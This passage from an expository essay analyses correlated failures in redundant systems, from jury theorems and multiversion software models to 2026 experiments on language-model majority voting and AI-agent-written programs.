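To show what can go wrong, they suppose that half of all problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. An individual is right 74% of the time. A very large group is right on nearly all the easy problems and wrong on nearly all the difficult ones, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. With these numbers, the voting formula gives an accuracy of 74.2% for a group of three and 73.9% for a group of seven, so a group of seven is already slightly worse than one person.

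They also prove that larger groups do better if competence "tends to exceed" one half, meaning that a value above one half is at least as probable as the value the same distance below it. This is Eckhardt and Lee's condition with right and wrong exchanged. The limit also matches theirs, since the accuracy of a very large group approaches the proportion of problems with competence above one half, plus half the proportion at exactly one half. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, a panel of economists of any size will be right at most 80% of the time.

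The two bodies of work use the same mathematics, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that real voters or programs behave this way. The jury literature also offers an explanation of what makes a problem hard enough to cross the threshold. Someone who knew nothing could guess on a yes-or-no question and be right half the time, so doing worse takes something misleading, such as bad evidence or a faulty theory that everyone shares.

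Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that defenders of the theorem switch between two ways of looking at a vote, neither of which justifies assuming both independence and competence. If we consider one particular problem, independence is reasonable, but we can't know whether the voters are competent on it. If we consider a whole class of problems, it is reasonable to think that voters are usually competent, but their votes are no longer independent.

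Knowing whether a particular problem is misleading generally requires knowing its answer. If the evidence pushes nearly everyone towards "yes", an observer can conclude only that competence on the problem is either very high or very low. Similarly, putting a hard research question to a vote helps if θ is below the threshold, but being certain whether it is generally requires already knowing the answer, which would make the vote unnecessary.

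### What happens when one AI model votes with itself?

Language models allow a direct test because a researcher can ask one model the same question dozens of times. Each answer is a version, and the model with its instructions and settings is the production process.

All these formulas rely on conditional independence, so a test should begin there. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied votes that had reached a wrong answer. They estimated how often a model gave each possible answer to a question, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the simulated agreement with the observed agreement. For five openly available models on two sets of hard questions, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the observed agreement. Each model's repeated answers to a question seemed to behave like independent draws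 from a fixed distribution.

The simulation reproduced less of the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, especially on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical rather than multiple-choice answers. There it accounted for 59% to 78% of the agreement. But those answers came from 53 people who had each written their own instructions to the models, so they were not all produced the same way. Allowing preferences to vary between runs more than accounted for the remainder.

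*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that voting can do harm. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each gave at least 64 answers to every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

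Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the possible gains and losses are unequal. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and some wrong answer more often, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and every wrong answer less often, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. Bahuguna found a few questions on which accuracy rose, by as much as 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and many on which it fell, by as much as 47 and 46 points. On the questions with the largest losses, the model must have given the right answer nearly half the time and one wrong answer slightly more often.

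Bahuguna predicted in advance that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of questions, then tested this on 151 held-out questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% and 65.6% of them for the two models, and it did not raise Qwen's average accuracy. These percentages count every decrease, however small. Llama's single answers were barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen is the more informative case. The test also favours this effect because its wrong options are designed to be plausible, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

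The harm would be avoidable if we could tell which questions were safe to vote on. Using the right answers to choose the best number of votes for each question would have improved Qwen's accuracy by an estimated 10 to 12 points over a single answer. Bahuguna tried to get some of this gain without knowing the answers, by taking eight samples first, accepting the most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. Accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as voting on every question. A rule based on the model's confidence in its word choices did no better. Dietrich's problem therefore arises in practice, at least for these two rules and two models.

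Eckhardt and Lee's best number of versions has a counterpart in language models. As Bahuguna notes, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the accuracy of a majority vote among language-model answers can rise and then fall as the number of answers grows. Like Eckhardt and Lee, they attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect checker, which would pick a correct response whenever there was one, would therefore have gained 9.3 percentage points over the vote using the same responses.

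A checker would not have corrected most of the failures. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases (uncertainty range 32% to 56%). If each attempt had even a one-in-ten chance of success, all 16 would fail only 19% of the time. So for many of these questions θ, the chance that an attempt fails, was probably very close to 1. θ^N then falls slowly as N grows, so a modest number of extra attempts achieves little even with a checker.

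Ma and Zhang also collected eight more responses from the same model and replaced the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Few votes changed for better or worse when five or six of the eight had to agree, and none did when seven or eight had to. This would be expected if the new responses come from the same distribution as the old. Having the model write programs, and running them to get answers, helped more. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no right ones wrong.

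There is only partial evidence on whether the strongest models behave like Qwen and Llama. Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models but could not on an affordable commercial service, because one was unavailable and the others often reached their output limit before answering. For the GPT-4.1 models, Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that a vote over 50 answers was more accurate than the average single answer in all eight combinations of model, test and instructions. The gains were about 1 to 3 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 4 to 7 on AIME, where wrong answers can vary more. These gains are averages, though, and Bahuguna's results show that an average can hide many losses.

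A stronger model should have a lower θ on most questions, so voting should do harm on fewer of them, but on present evidence many of its remaining errors are of the kind that voting reinforces. Bahuguna describes a 2026 study, by a different group led by another Zhang, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, the model gave a consistent answer at least 80% of the time when the researchers reworded the question. In more than three quarters of those cases, the wrong answer was identical under every rewording. The study reworded questions rather than repeating them, but answers that stay the same under rewording would probably stay the same under repetition too. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues, who found that errors a model repeats from sample to sample do not become less frequent as models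 get larger.

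## Can versions built by different methods do better?

Lardner's advice to check a calculation by different methods has a counterpart in software engineering called *forced diversity*, in which managers require teams to use different languages, algorithms or tests instead of leaving the differences to chance. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to cover this case. In the extended model, versions built by different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but this isn't guaranteed.

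### Two difficulty functions

A *methodology* is the set of constraints a manager imposes on the team developing a version. Littlewood and Miller treat it as a sequence of decisions, such as which language to use and how to test the program. Two languages and two ways of testing give four methodologies. Each methodology makes some programs more likely and others impossible, so each has its own difficulty function. For methodology A, this function is θA(x), the probability that a version drawn at random from A fails on input x. For methodology B, it is θB(x).

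The versions are still separate draws, so their failures are independent once the input is fixed, and both fail on x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the input profile gives

P(A and B both fail) = Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, the average over inputs of (θA(x) − E[θA]) × (θB(x) − E[θB]). An input raises the covariance if it is harder than average for both methods or easier than average for both, and lowers it if it is harder than average for one and easier for the other. If A and B have the same difficulty function, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula is Eckhardt and Lee's.

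A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. Suppose methods A and B each have the difficulties of the two-class example (0.02 on routine questions and 0.7 on the 10% that are frontier), but the questions that are frontier for A are routine for B and the other way round. Two attempts by the same method still both fail on 4.9% of questions. One attempt by each method gives

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0031

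The probability that both fail is less than half the 0.0077 expected under independence. When A fails, B's chance of failing drops from 8.8% to 3.5%, because A's failure makes it more likely that the question is easy for B. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, points out that the probability of joint failure could even be zero for two methods that each produce faulty programs, if no input can make programs from both methods fail.

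### Why nobody can assume a negative covariance

If engineers could show that the covariance was negative, they could multiply the two failure probabilities to get a cautious estimate of the chance that both versions fail. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real application. Estimating the covariance, like estimating θ(x), takes far more versions than a real project has.

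Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation, which always has the same sign as the covariance, for two experiments that had produced enough versions. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment and negative in an error-seeding experiment, in which researchers deliberately plant errors in programs. The negative result came from 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. Littlewood and colleagues call this case "rather a contrived one". It proves that a negative correlation is possible, but it is poor evidence that ordinary development would produce one.

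Even methods that look very different may have difficulty with the same cases. In some reactor protection systems, one channel triggers a shutdown based on temperature readings and the other based on pressure readings. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) modelled such systems in *Design Diversity* and concluded that the two channels' failures would probably still be positively correlated. Using different sensors protects against a broken sensor, but an emergency that is hard for one channel's programmers to handle may also be hard for the other's.

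There is also an arithmetical reason to expect positive values when programs are reliable. Salako shows that for two particular programs the covariance equals

P(both fail) × P(neither fails) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

Two reliable programs both succeed on nearly every input, so the first product almost equals P(both fail). Suppose each program fails alone on one input in 1,000. The second product is then one in a million, and the covariance is positive if the programs fail together on even slightly more than one input in a million. Salako suggests this may explain why, among Knight and Leveson's programs, no pair that ever failed together had a negative correlation.

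### Choosing inputs and choosing programs

The duality that Littlewood and Miller found between inputs and programs is easiest to see in a table with a row for every possible program, a column for every input, and a mark wherever a program fails. The weighted average of a column is the difficulty of that input, θ(x). The weighted average of a row is the failure probability of that program, which we can call φ. Eckhardt and Lee's model draws one column and two rows, meaning that two programs receive the same input. Drawing one row and two columns instead gives one program two separate inputs, and the same algebra applies:

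P(the program fails on both inputs) = E[φ]² + Var(φ)

The variance now measures how much programs differ in quality. A failure is evidence that the program is poor, just as in the original model it is evidence that the input is hard. In the earlier example with five inputs and four programs, a randomly drawn program has a 0.58% chance of failing on a randomly drawn input. If it fails, its chance of failing on a second randomly drawn input is 0.80%.

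With two methodologies, Cov(θA, θB) equals the average covariance between the failures of two particular programs, taken over every pair the methods might produce. The covariance between methods can therefore be negative even when the covariance for the pair a manager actually gets is positive. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, point out that the extended model, like the original, gives no general way to measure the diversity of one real pair.

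### When is mixing better than repeating?

A mixed pair can be worth having without beating independence. It only has to beat two versions built by the same method. Write AA for two versions built by method A, BB for two built by B, and AB for one of each. Salako gives a short proof, which he credits to Lorenzo Strigini, that starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = P(AA fails) + P(BB fails) − 2 P(AB fails)

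Here "fails" means that both versions fail. Rearranging gives

P(AB fails) = ½[P(AA fails) + P(BB fails)] − ½E[(θA − θB)²]

So a mixed pair is at least as reliable as the average of the two unmixed pairs, which is the reliability to expect from tossing a coin to choose one method for both versions. Its advantage depends on how much the difficulty functions differ. Littlewood and Miller had already proved that if AA and BB are equally reliable, AB is at least as reliable as either.

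"Equally reliable" has to refer to the pairs. Littlewood and colleagues state the result more broadly, for methods whose single versions are equally reliable, but that condition isn't sufficient. Suppose half of all inputs are easy and half are hard. Method A fails on 5% of easy inputs and 15% of hard ones, while method B fails on none of the easy inputs and 20% of the hard ones. Each method fails 10% of the time overall. Yet two versions built by A both fail with probability 0.0125, while one version from each method both fail with probability 0.015, because B fails more often than A on the hard inputs, where A is already weak.

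For an example closer to research, suppose two methods answer routine questions equally well, but each is weak on a different tenth of the questions, which the other handles fairly well. The difficulties are again invented.

| Share of questions | θA | θB | Contribution to AA failing | Contribution to AB failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0490 | 0.0140 |
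| 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0040 | 0.0140 |
| All questions | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.028 |

Replacing the second A attempt with a B attempt cuts the probability of joint failure by 47%. The mixed pair still fails together two and a half times as often as it would if their failures were independent (0.106² ≈ 0.011). The covariance is positive even though the methods have opposite weaknesses. B fails on 20% of the questions that are hard for A, which is much better than A's 70% but still nearly twice B's average. For the covariance to reach zero, each method would have to fail on only about 6% of the questions that the other finds hard.

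### Three or more versions

Littlewood and Miller also considered systems with more versions than methods. For a 1-out-of-N system, which succeeds if any version is right, they proved that if the methods are otherwise equal, the best design uses all of them and spreads the versions as evenly as possible. With five versions and methods A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of hard question, and methods A, B and C each have θ = 0.7 on a different kind and 0.2 on the other two. Five attempts by A all fail on 5.6% of these questions. With three attempts by A and one each by B and C (AAABC), all five fail on 0.53%, and with AABBC on 0.30%. The third attempt by A helps least on the questions where A is weak, which are where AAABC most often fails.

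The same advice can be wrong for a majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues report that three methods with the same failure probability can be constructed so that a vote among versions from different methods is worse than a vote among three versions from one method. That vote can in turn be worse than using three identical copies of a single program. This happens, for example, when three kinds of question are equally common, as before, but each method now always succeeds on a different kind and fails 90% of the time on the other two.

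| System | Majority vote fails | Perfect checker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one version | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Three versions built by A | 0.648 | 0.486 |
| One version each from A, B and C | 0.810 | 0 |

With a perfect checker, mixing methods removes every failure, because one version always has the right answer. In a majority vote, the other two versions usually outnumber it. If all three versions use method A, their right answers fall on the same kind of question, so the vote gets those questions right. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best design of a two-out-of-three system, except under conditions that nobody could verify in practice.

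Mixing methods doesn't always harm a vote. In the two-method example, replacing one of three A attempts with a B attempt reduces the vote's failure probability from 0.090 to 0.085. If a perfect checker picks the answer instead, the same replacement reduces the failure probability from 0.035 to 0.013. A research group that can recognise a right answer therefore has much more to gain from varying its methods than one that can only take a vote.

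### When one method is better than the other

Littlewood and colleagues warn that starting with the most reliable method and choosing the partner that differs from it most can make the pair worse. In one example, 80% of questions are still routine, with θ = 0.02 for both methods. On another 10%, A has θ = 0.3 and B has 0.2, and on the last 10%, A has 0.1 and B has 0.9. B differs strongly from A and does better on A's hardest questions, but AA fails with probability 0.010 and AB with probability 0.015. B fails so often on the last group that it is rarely right when A is wrong there. In the simplest case, which Salako describes, A is at least as good as B on every input, so replacing an A version with a B version can never help.

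One version from each of two inferior methods can also beat two versions from the best method. Suppose the best method has θ = 0.3 on a fifth of the questions and 0.02 on the rest. One version then fails on 7.6% of questions, and two versions both fail on 1.8%. The two methods described at the start, whose frontier questions did not overlap, each fail on 8.8%. But with one version from each, both fail on only 0.31% of questions, about a sixth as often as two versions from the best method.

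Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, think that engineers are unlikely to recognise such a case. People seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods in detail. What they do know is usually about the mistakes developers tend to make, but the calculation depends on which inputs make those mistakes cause failures, and how often those inputs arrive. Preventing two teams from making the same mistakes might achieve almost nothing if those mistakes hardly ever affect the output.

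Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating the teams first, then adding any other difference that is cheap, could plausibly help and has no evident drawback. They broadly accept the common view that differences in requirements and algorithms matter more than differences in programming language, which can guide managers who have to choose. Teams that start from different designs also tend to write different code, so a difference introduced early can protect against later mistakes. This advice rests on engineering judgement, because Littlewood and Strigini had no statistical evidence of how well each measure works.

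### Questions that every method finds hard

In a variant of the two-method example, 5% of the questions move out of the routine group and have θ = 0.9 for both methods. Everything else stays the same.

| | AA fails | AB fails | Reduction from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.053 | 0.028 | 47% |
| With 5% hard for both methods | 0.094 | 0.069 | 27% |

Mixing still reduces a pair's failure probability by 0.025 in absolute terms, because by Strigini's inequality the advantage depends only on the gap between θA and θB, which is zero on the new questions. The new questions add 0.05 × 0.9², or about 0.04, to the failure probability of any pair, mixed or not. Although they are only one question in 20, they account for 59% of the mixed pair's failures.

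A better-matched pair of methods could reduce the other 41%, but the chance that two attempts both fail can't drop below 0.04 until somebody finds a method that makes those questions easier. On those questions, adding a third or fourth method with the same θ of 0.9 helps no more than repeating the first. Even with a perfect checker, ten attempts all fail on 35% of them, however the attempts are divided among the methods.

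## What happened when independently built programs were tested?

Eckhardt and Lee's proof leaves open how much difficulty varies between inputs in real software. Measuring that requires many programs written for the same job. Knight and Leveson obtained such programs from students in the 1980s, and another group repeated their experiment with AI coding agents in 2026.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

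For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system. It took up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results into a decision on whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and sent their questions by email.

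Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program and hidden the overlap that Knight and Leveson wanted to measure. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such tests corresponded to about 20 years of real use.

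The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 tests, or 0.07%. The worst failed on 9,656. But at least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. According to Shape of Code, independent failures would have produced about 127 tests with more than one failure. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations too high, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

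Counting tests in this way understates the overlap, because a test that eight programs fail counts the same as a test that two fail. The published counts imply that the average pair of programs failed together on 13 of the million tests, 36 times the 0.36 expected under independence. If one randomly chosen program failed a test, another had a 1.8% chance of failing it too, compared with 0.07% across all tests.

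Diversity still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that a majority vote among three programs was on average about ten times more reliable than a single program. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later gave failure rates of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three, which is closer to a twentyfold improvement.

The number of shared failures varied widely from pair to pair. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those tests too. Any majority vote among three programs that includes both will therefore fail at least 323 times, while 18 of the 27 programs failed fewer times than that on their own. By contrast, an Irvine program that failed 260 times never failed on the same test as any Virginia program.

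### What did the programmers find difficult?

Knight and Leveson used a questionnaire to ask the students which parts they had found most difficult, and found the answers "surprisingly similar". This fits the idea that some parts of a task are hard for nearly everyone, but it is weak evidence for the model. Knight and Leveson give no breakdown of the answers, so we can't check whether the students named the parts where their programs later failed. Programmers may also take more care over the parts they find difficult, and so get them right.

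The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a program keeps only six significant digits. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times.

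Another shared fault made programs fail on the same inputs. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, some students checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees, or the reverse. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. Whenever the second failed, so did the first. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause correlated failures.

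Knight and Leveson suggested that so many faults were shared because some parts of the problem were harder, and perhaps also because testing removed one-off slips but left common misconceptions behind. They didn't think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. As Thomas (2026) remembers it in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, their explanation was that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights. The cause could have been the programmers' general education in programming and mathematics, but not the teaching at one university, because all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities.

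The task may also have exaggerated the overlap. Most of the 15 conditions ask whether "at least one" set of points has some property, so they can mask errors as the yes-or-no programs that Bishop describes do. He calculates that this masking could by itself make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, and he calls the task "something of a 'worst case'". The 36-fold excess is within that range. Masking can't explain all the coincident failures, though, because some students made equivalent mistakes.

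NASA's experiment with 20 programs for a set of motion sensors offers a useful comparison, because its calculations left little room for masking. The overlap was still serious. Bishop reports that a vote among three programs failed only about four times less often than one program, largely because many programs contained nearly identical faults. (An earlier NASA report, which Knight and Leveson cite in their reply, implies an improvement of about thirty times, but Bishop's figure comes from a statistically unbiased estimate.)

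Avizienis and some of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs. Knight and Leveson replied that they found no evidence that the critics' latest experiment had tested for independence. A later flight-control experiment, which used a stricter process and much more extensive testing, gives some support to the critics' advice. Its programs had fewer faults in common, and Bishop puts the improvement from voting at about 13 times, which is better than NASA's result but no better than Knight and Leveson's.

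### AI coding agents and the same specification

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the specification from 1986, word for word, to AI coding agents, which let a language model write, run and correct code. They combined five agents, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) in 69 ways, and each combination produced one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Only four of the other 21 gave wrong answers. In 12 cases the agent failed to deliver what it was asked for, and five programs crashed immediately.

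When Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in the students' experiment, but the lower ratio does not by itself show that the agents' programs were more independent.

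The failures overlapped far more than that. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those 18 failed on no others. The figures 18 and 16 follow from the published counts of identical pairs and of failing groups of three. The total of 429 counts each of these 419 inputs once, even though 18 programs failed on it. The table's comparison of the two experiments avoids this problem.

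| Failures per million tests | Students' programs | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 | 387 |
| Both programs in a pair, on average | 13 | 57 |
| Both programs in a pair, if independent | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Majority vote among three, on average | 37 | 131 |

The average agent-written program was almost twice as reliable as the average student's program, but two agent-written programs failed together more than four times as often as two student programs. This was about 550 times as often as expected if their failures were independent. Voting among three programs made the agents' programs three times as reliable and the students' 19 times as reliable. The single-program figures and the agents' voting figure come directly from the experiments, and the rest were calculated from their published counts.

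Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent them from failing on the same tests. In 146 pairs, the two programs were in different languages and each failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of this overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points, taken at fixed intervals from the radar data, fit within a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but that isn't always the smallest circle containing them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost on a line and fit within a circle of radius 1. The circle through all three has a radius of about 5, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

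Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. They found that an ambiguity in two other conditions, about how to measure an angle, caused some failures. But the circle conditions are clearly worded. The program must determine whether the points can be contained "within or on a circle" of the given radius. Programmers who got this wrong seem more likely to have taken a tempting shortcut in geometry than to have made a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence.

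Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 programs. A majority vote never failed in 68% of these groups, while 56% of single programs never failed. Voting removed nearly all the failures of the worst program, because about 10,000 of them were on inputs that no other program failed on. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two or three programs in the group had made it, as in 31% of groups. Each of those groups failed on all 419 inputs, and no group failed on more.

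Such a group cannot get below 419, but a vote among more programs could. On these inputs 18 of the 48 programs fail, so the estimated difficulty is 0.375, below the threshold of one half at which voting starts to do harm. A vote among all 48 would be right on every one of these inputs, by 30 to 18.

The margin depends heavily on which agents take part. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, and without them the difficulty of the 419 inputs rises to 49% (18 of the remaining 37 programs). Adding more programs like those 37 would barely help. Ron and colleagues conclude that varying the agent, model and language did not amount to using different methodologies in Littlewood and Miller's sense. That fairly describes the whole group, but Codex's record suggests that the choice of agent still mattered. The evidence is limited, because the 11 programs came from only five related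 models.

The experiment covers one small problem, and each combination of agent, model and language wrote only one program. The specification has been public for 40 years, so the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training. Several of the models are successive versions from the same company and may share mistakes because of their common origin, so they are poor substitutes for programmers who have never met.

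### Twelve models on 224 problems

The circle mistake could be peculiar to one task. In July 2026 Nogueira and colleagues published a broader study of 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models attempted each problem five times for every combination of five languages and three styles of instruction, producing 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

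For each pair of programs, the researchers counted the tests that both failed, subtracted the number expected if failures were independent, and divided by the standard deviation. A score of zero means that the number of shared failures equals the expected number. If two programs fail 10 and 20 tests out of 100, the expected number is two, and a score of 2 means between four and five shared failures.

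The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more aligned under harder conditions. That is plausible, but the scores exaggerate the increase because, for a given correlation, this kind of score rises with the number of tests. Each problem had on average about 21 edge cases and 10 ordinary tests, so the score would rise from 2.04 to about 3.0 even if the correlation stayed the same.

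In simulated votes, a group of programs solved a problem only if a majority of them passed each test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The improvement with three programs was only 0.43 of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and with five it was 0.44.

| Fraction of the independent gain achieved | Three programs | Five programs |
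|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the style of instruction made little difference. The models whose failures were least correlated, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the gain expected from independent failures with five programs. But no combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, while the best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, had 0.97. As in Littlewood and Miller's theory, adding a different method to the best one may not improve reliability if the added method is too weak.

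These results provide limited evidence about hard problems because many of those were excluded. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too difficult. They counted a problem as too difficult if fewer than half of an earlier set of AI-written programs had passed at least a third of its tests. They reasoned that if nearly every program fails, the failures reflect a lack of ability and reveal little about differences in approach. They removed another 342 problems as too easy, and most of the rest because the solutions were too short.

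This is a sensible way to choose problems for comparing programs, but it leaves out half the collection, including the problems on which coincident failure is most common. Later discarding the programs that failed basic tests removes more of the worst failures. The study therefore gives no evidence about the hardest problems, where, under Eckhardt and Lee's model, a second version should help least. The study also computes its scores across tests within one problem. If each problem counted as a single input, as a research question would, differences in difficulty between problems would matter too, and the 824 excluded problems would be among those with the highest θ.

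### Is difficulty enough to explain the overlap?

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a misconception that many programmers share raises θ(x) just as a complicated calculation does, so counts of coincident failures don't show whether difficulty or shared faults caused them.

The model's averages don't depend on whether the same programs fail each time. In the agents' experiment, the same 18 programs failed on all 419 inputs. If a different 18 had failed on each input, the difficulty of every input would be unchanged, and so would the average failure rates for single programs, pairs and votes among three.

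| | Same 18 programs each time | Different 18 each time |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each of the 419 inputs | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average failures, vote among three | 131 | 131 |
| What happens to a particular group of three | 31% fail on all 419 inputs, the rest on none | nearly every group fails on roughly 131 |

Someone who has to rely on one group of three faces a very different risk in the two cases, and the remedy differs too. If the same 18 programs fail each time, running all 48 on just one of the 419 inputs would identify every program with the mistake, and removing those programs would eliminate all of these failures. If a different 18 fail each time, that test would reveal much less about the other 418 inputs. The students' programs fell between these extremes, since some failed only where another program also failed, while others had hardly any failures in common.

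Nogueira and colleagues' results add evidence that difficulty depends on who attempts the problem. Two programs from the same model had a higher overlap score than two from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. For GPT-OSS, one of the strongest models, the gap on edge cases was 1.47. Difficulties that affect all models equally can't explain this. Each model seems to have its own difficulty function, as in Littlewood and Miller's extension, and to repeat its mistakes when it tries again.

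The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which asked how values were connected on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Half of the 34 came from two models. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method where a much faster one was available. Four models produced 209 of them. The strongest models never made this mistake, so switching to one of those would have helped more than asking the same four to try again.

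## Do AI models find the same questions hard?

Someone checking an AI model's answer can ask the same model again or a different one. Nogueira and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their own mistakes, which favours asking a different one. But a different model helps little if the question is hard for nearly every model.

### Splitting joint failure into three parts

Suppose someone picks a model at random from a large pool and asks it question x. Let θₘ(x) be the probability that model m gets the question wrong. The difficulty θ(x) is the average of θₘ(x) over the pool.

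If another randomly chosen model makes the second attempt, the two attempts are separate draws, so Eckhardt and Lee's result applies:

P(two different models both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If the same model makes both attempts, and its attempts are independent once the question is fixed, it fails twice on x with probability θₘ(x)². The average of a set of squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so averaging over the models gives θ(x)² + Varₘ(θₘ(x)). The last term measures how much the models differ from one another on question x. Averaging over the questions then gives

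P(the same model fails twice) = E[θ]² + Var(θ) + E[Varₘ(θₘ)]

The first two terms are again the rate expected under independence and the contribution of shared difficulty, which here means difficulty for the pool as a whole. The term E[Varₘ(θₘ)] is the contribution of differences between models. It equals a checker's average gain from switching to another model in the pool, since switching within the pool does not reduce shared difficulty.

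In the two-class example, θ is 0.7 on frontier questions. Suppose this is an average over models that differ: on each frontier question, 60% of models fail with probability 0.9 and the other 40% fail with probability 0.4, and the models in each group change from question to question. The variance between models on a frontier question is then 0.06. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 questions, again using invented numbers.

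| | Joint failures per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Expected if failures were independent | 77.4 |
| Added by shared difficulty | 416.2 |
| **Two different models** | **493.6** |
| Added by differences between models | 60.0 |
| **The same model twice** | **553.6** |

Switching models prevents 11% of the joint failures here. If 70% of models always failed on a given frontier question and the rest never did, θ would still be 0.7, but switching would prevent 30% of the joint failures. Asking the same model again would then not help on frontier questions.

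Models differ in general ability as well as in their particular weaknesses. Suppose half the models fail on 10% of attempts at every question and the other half on 30%. Two attempts by one randomly chosen model both fail with probability 0.05, compared with 0.04 for one attempt each by two randomly chosen models. But two attempts by one of the better models both fail with probability only 0.01, so the best policy is to find a better model and use it for every attempt.

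### An experiment with rough estimates

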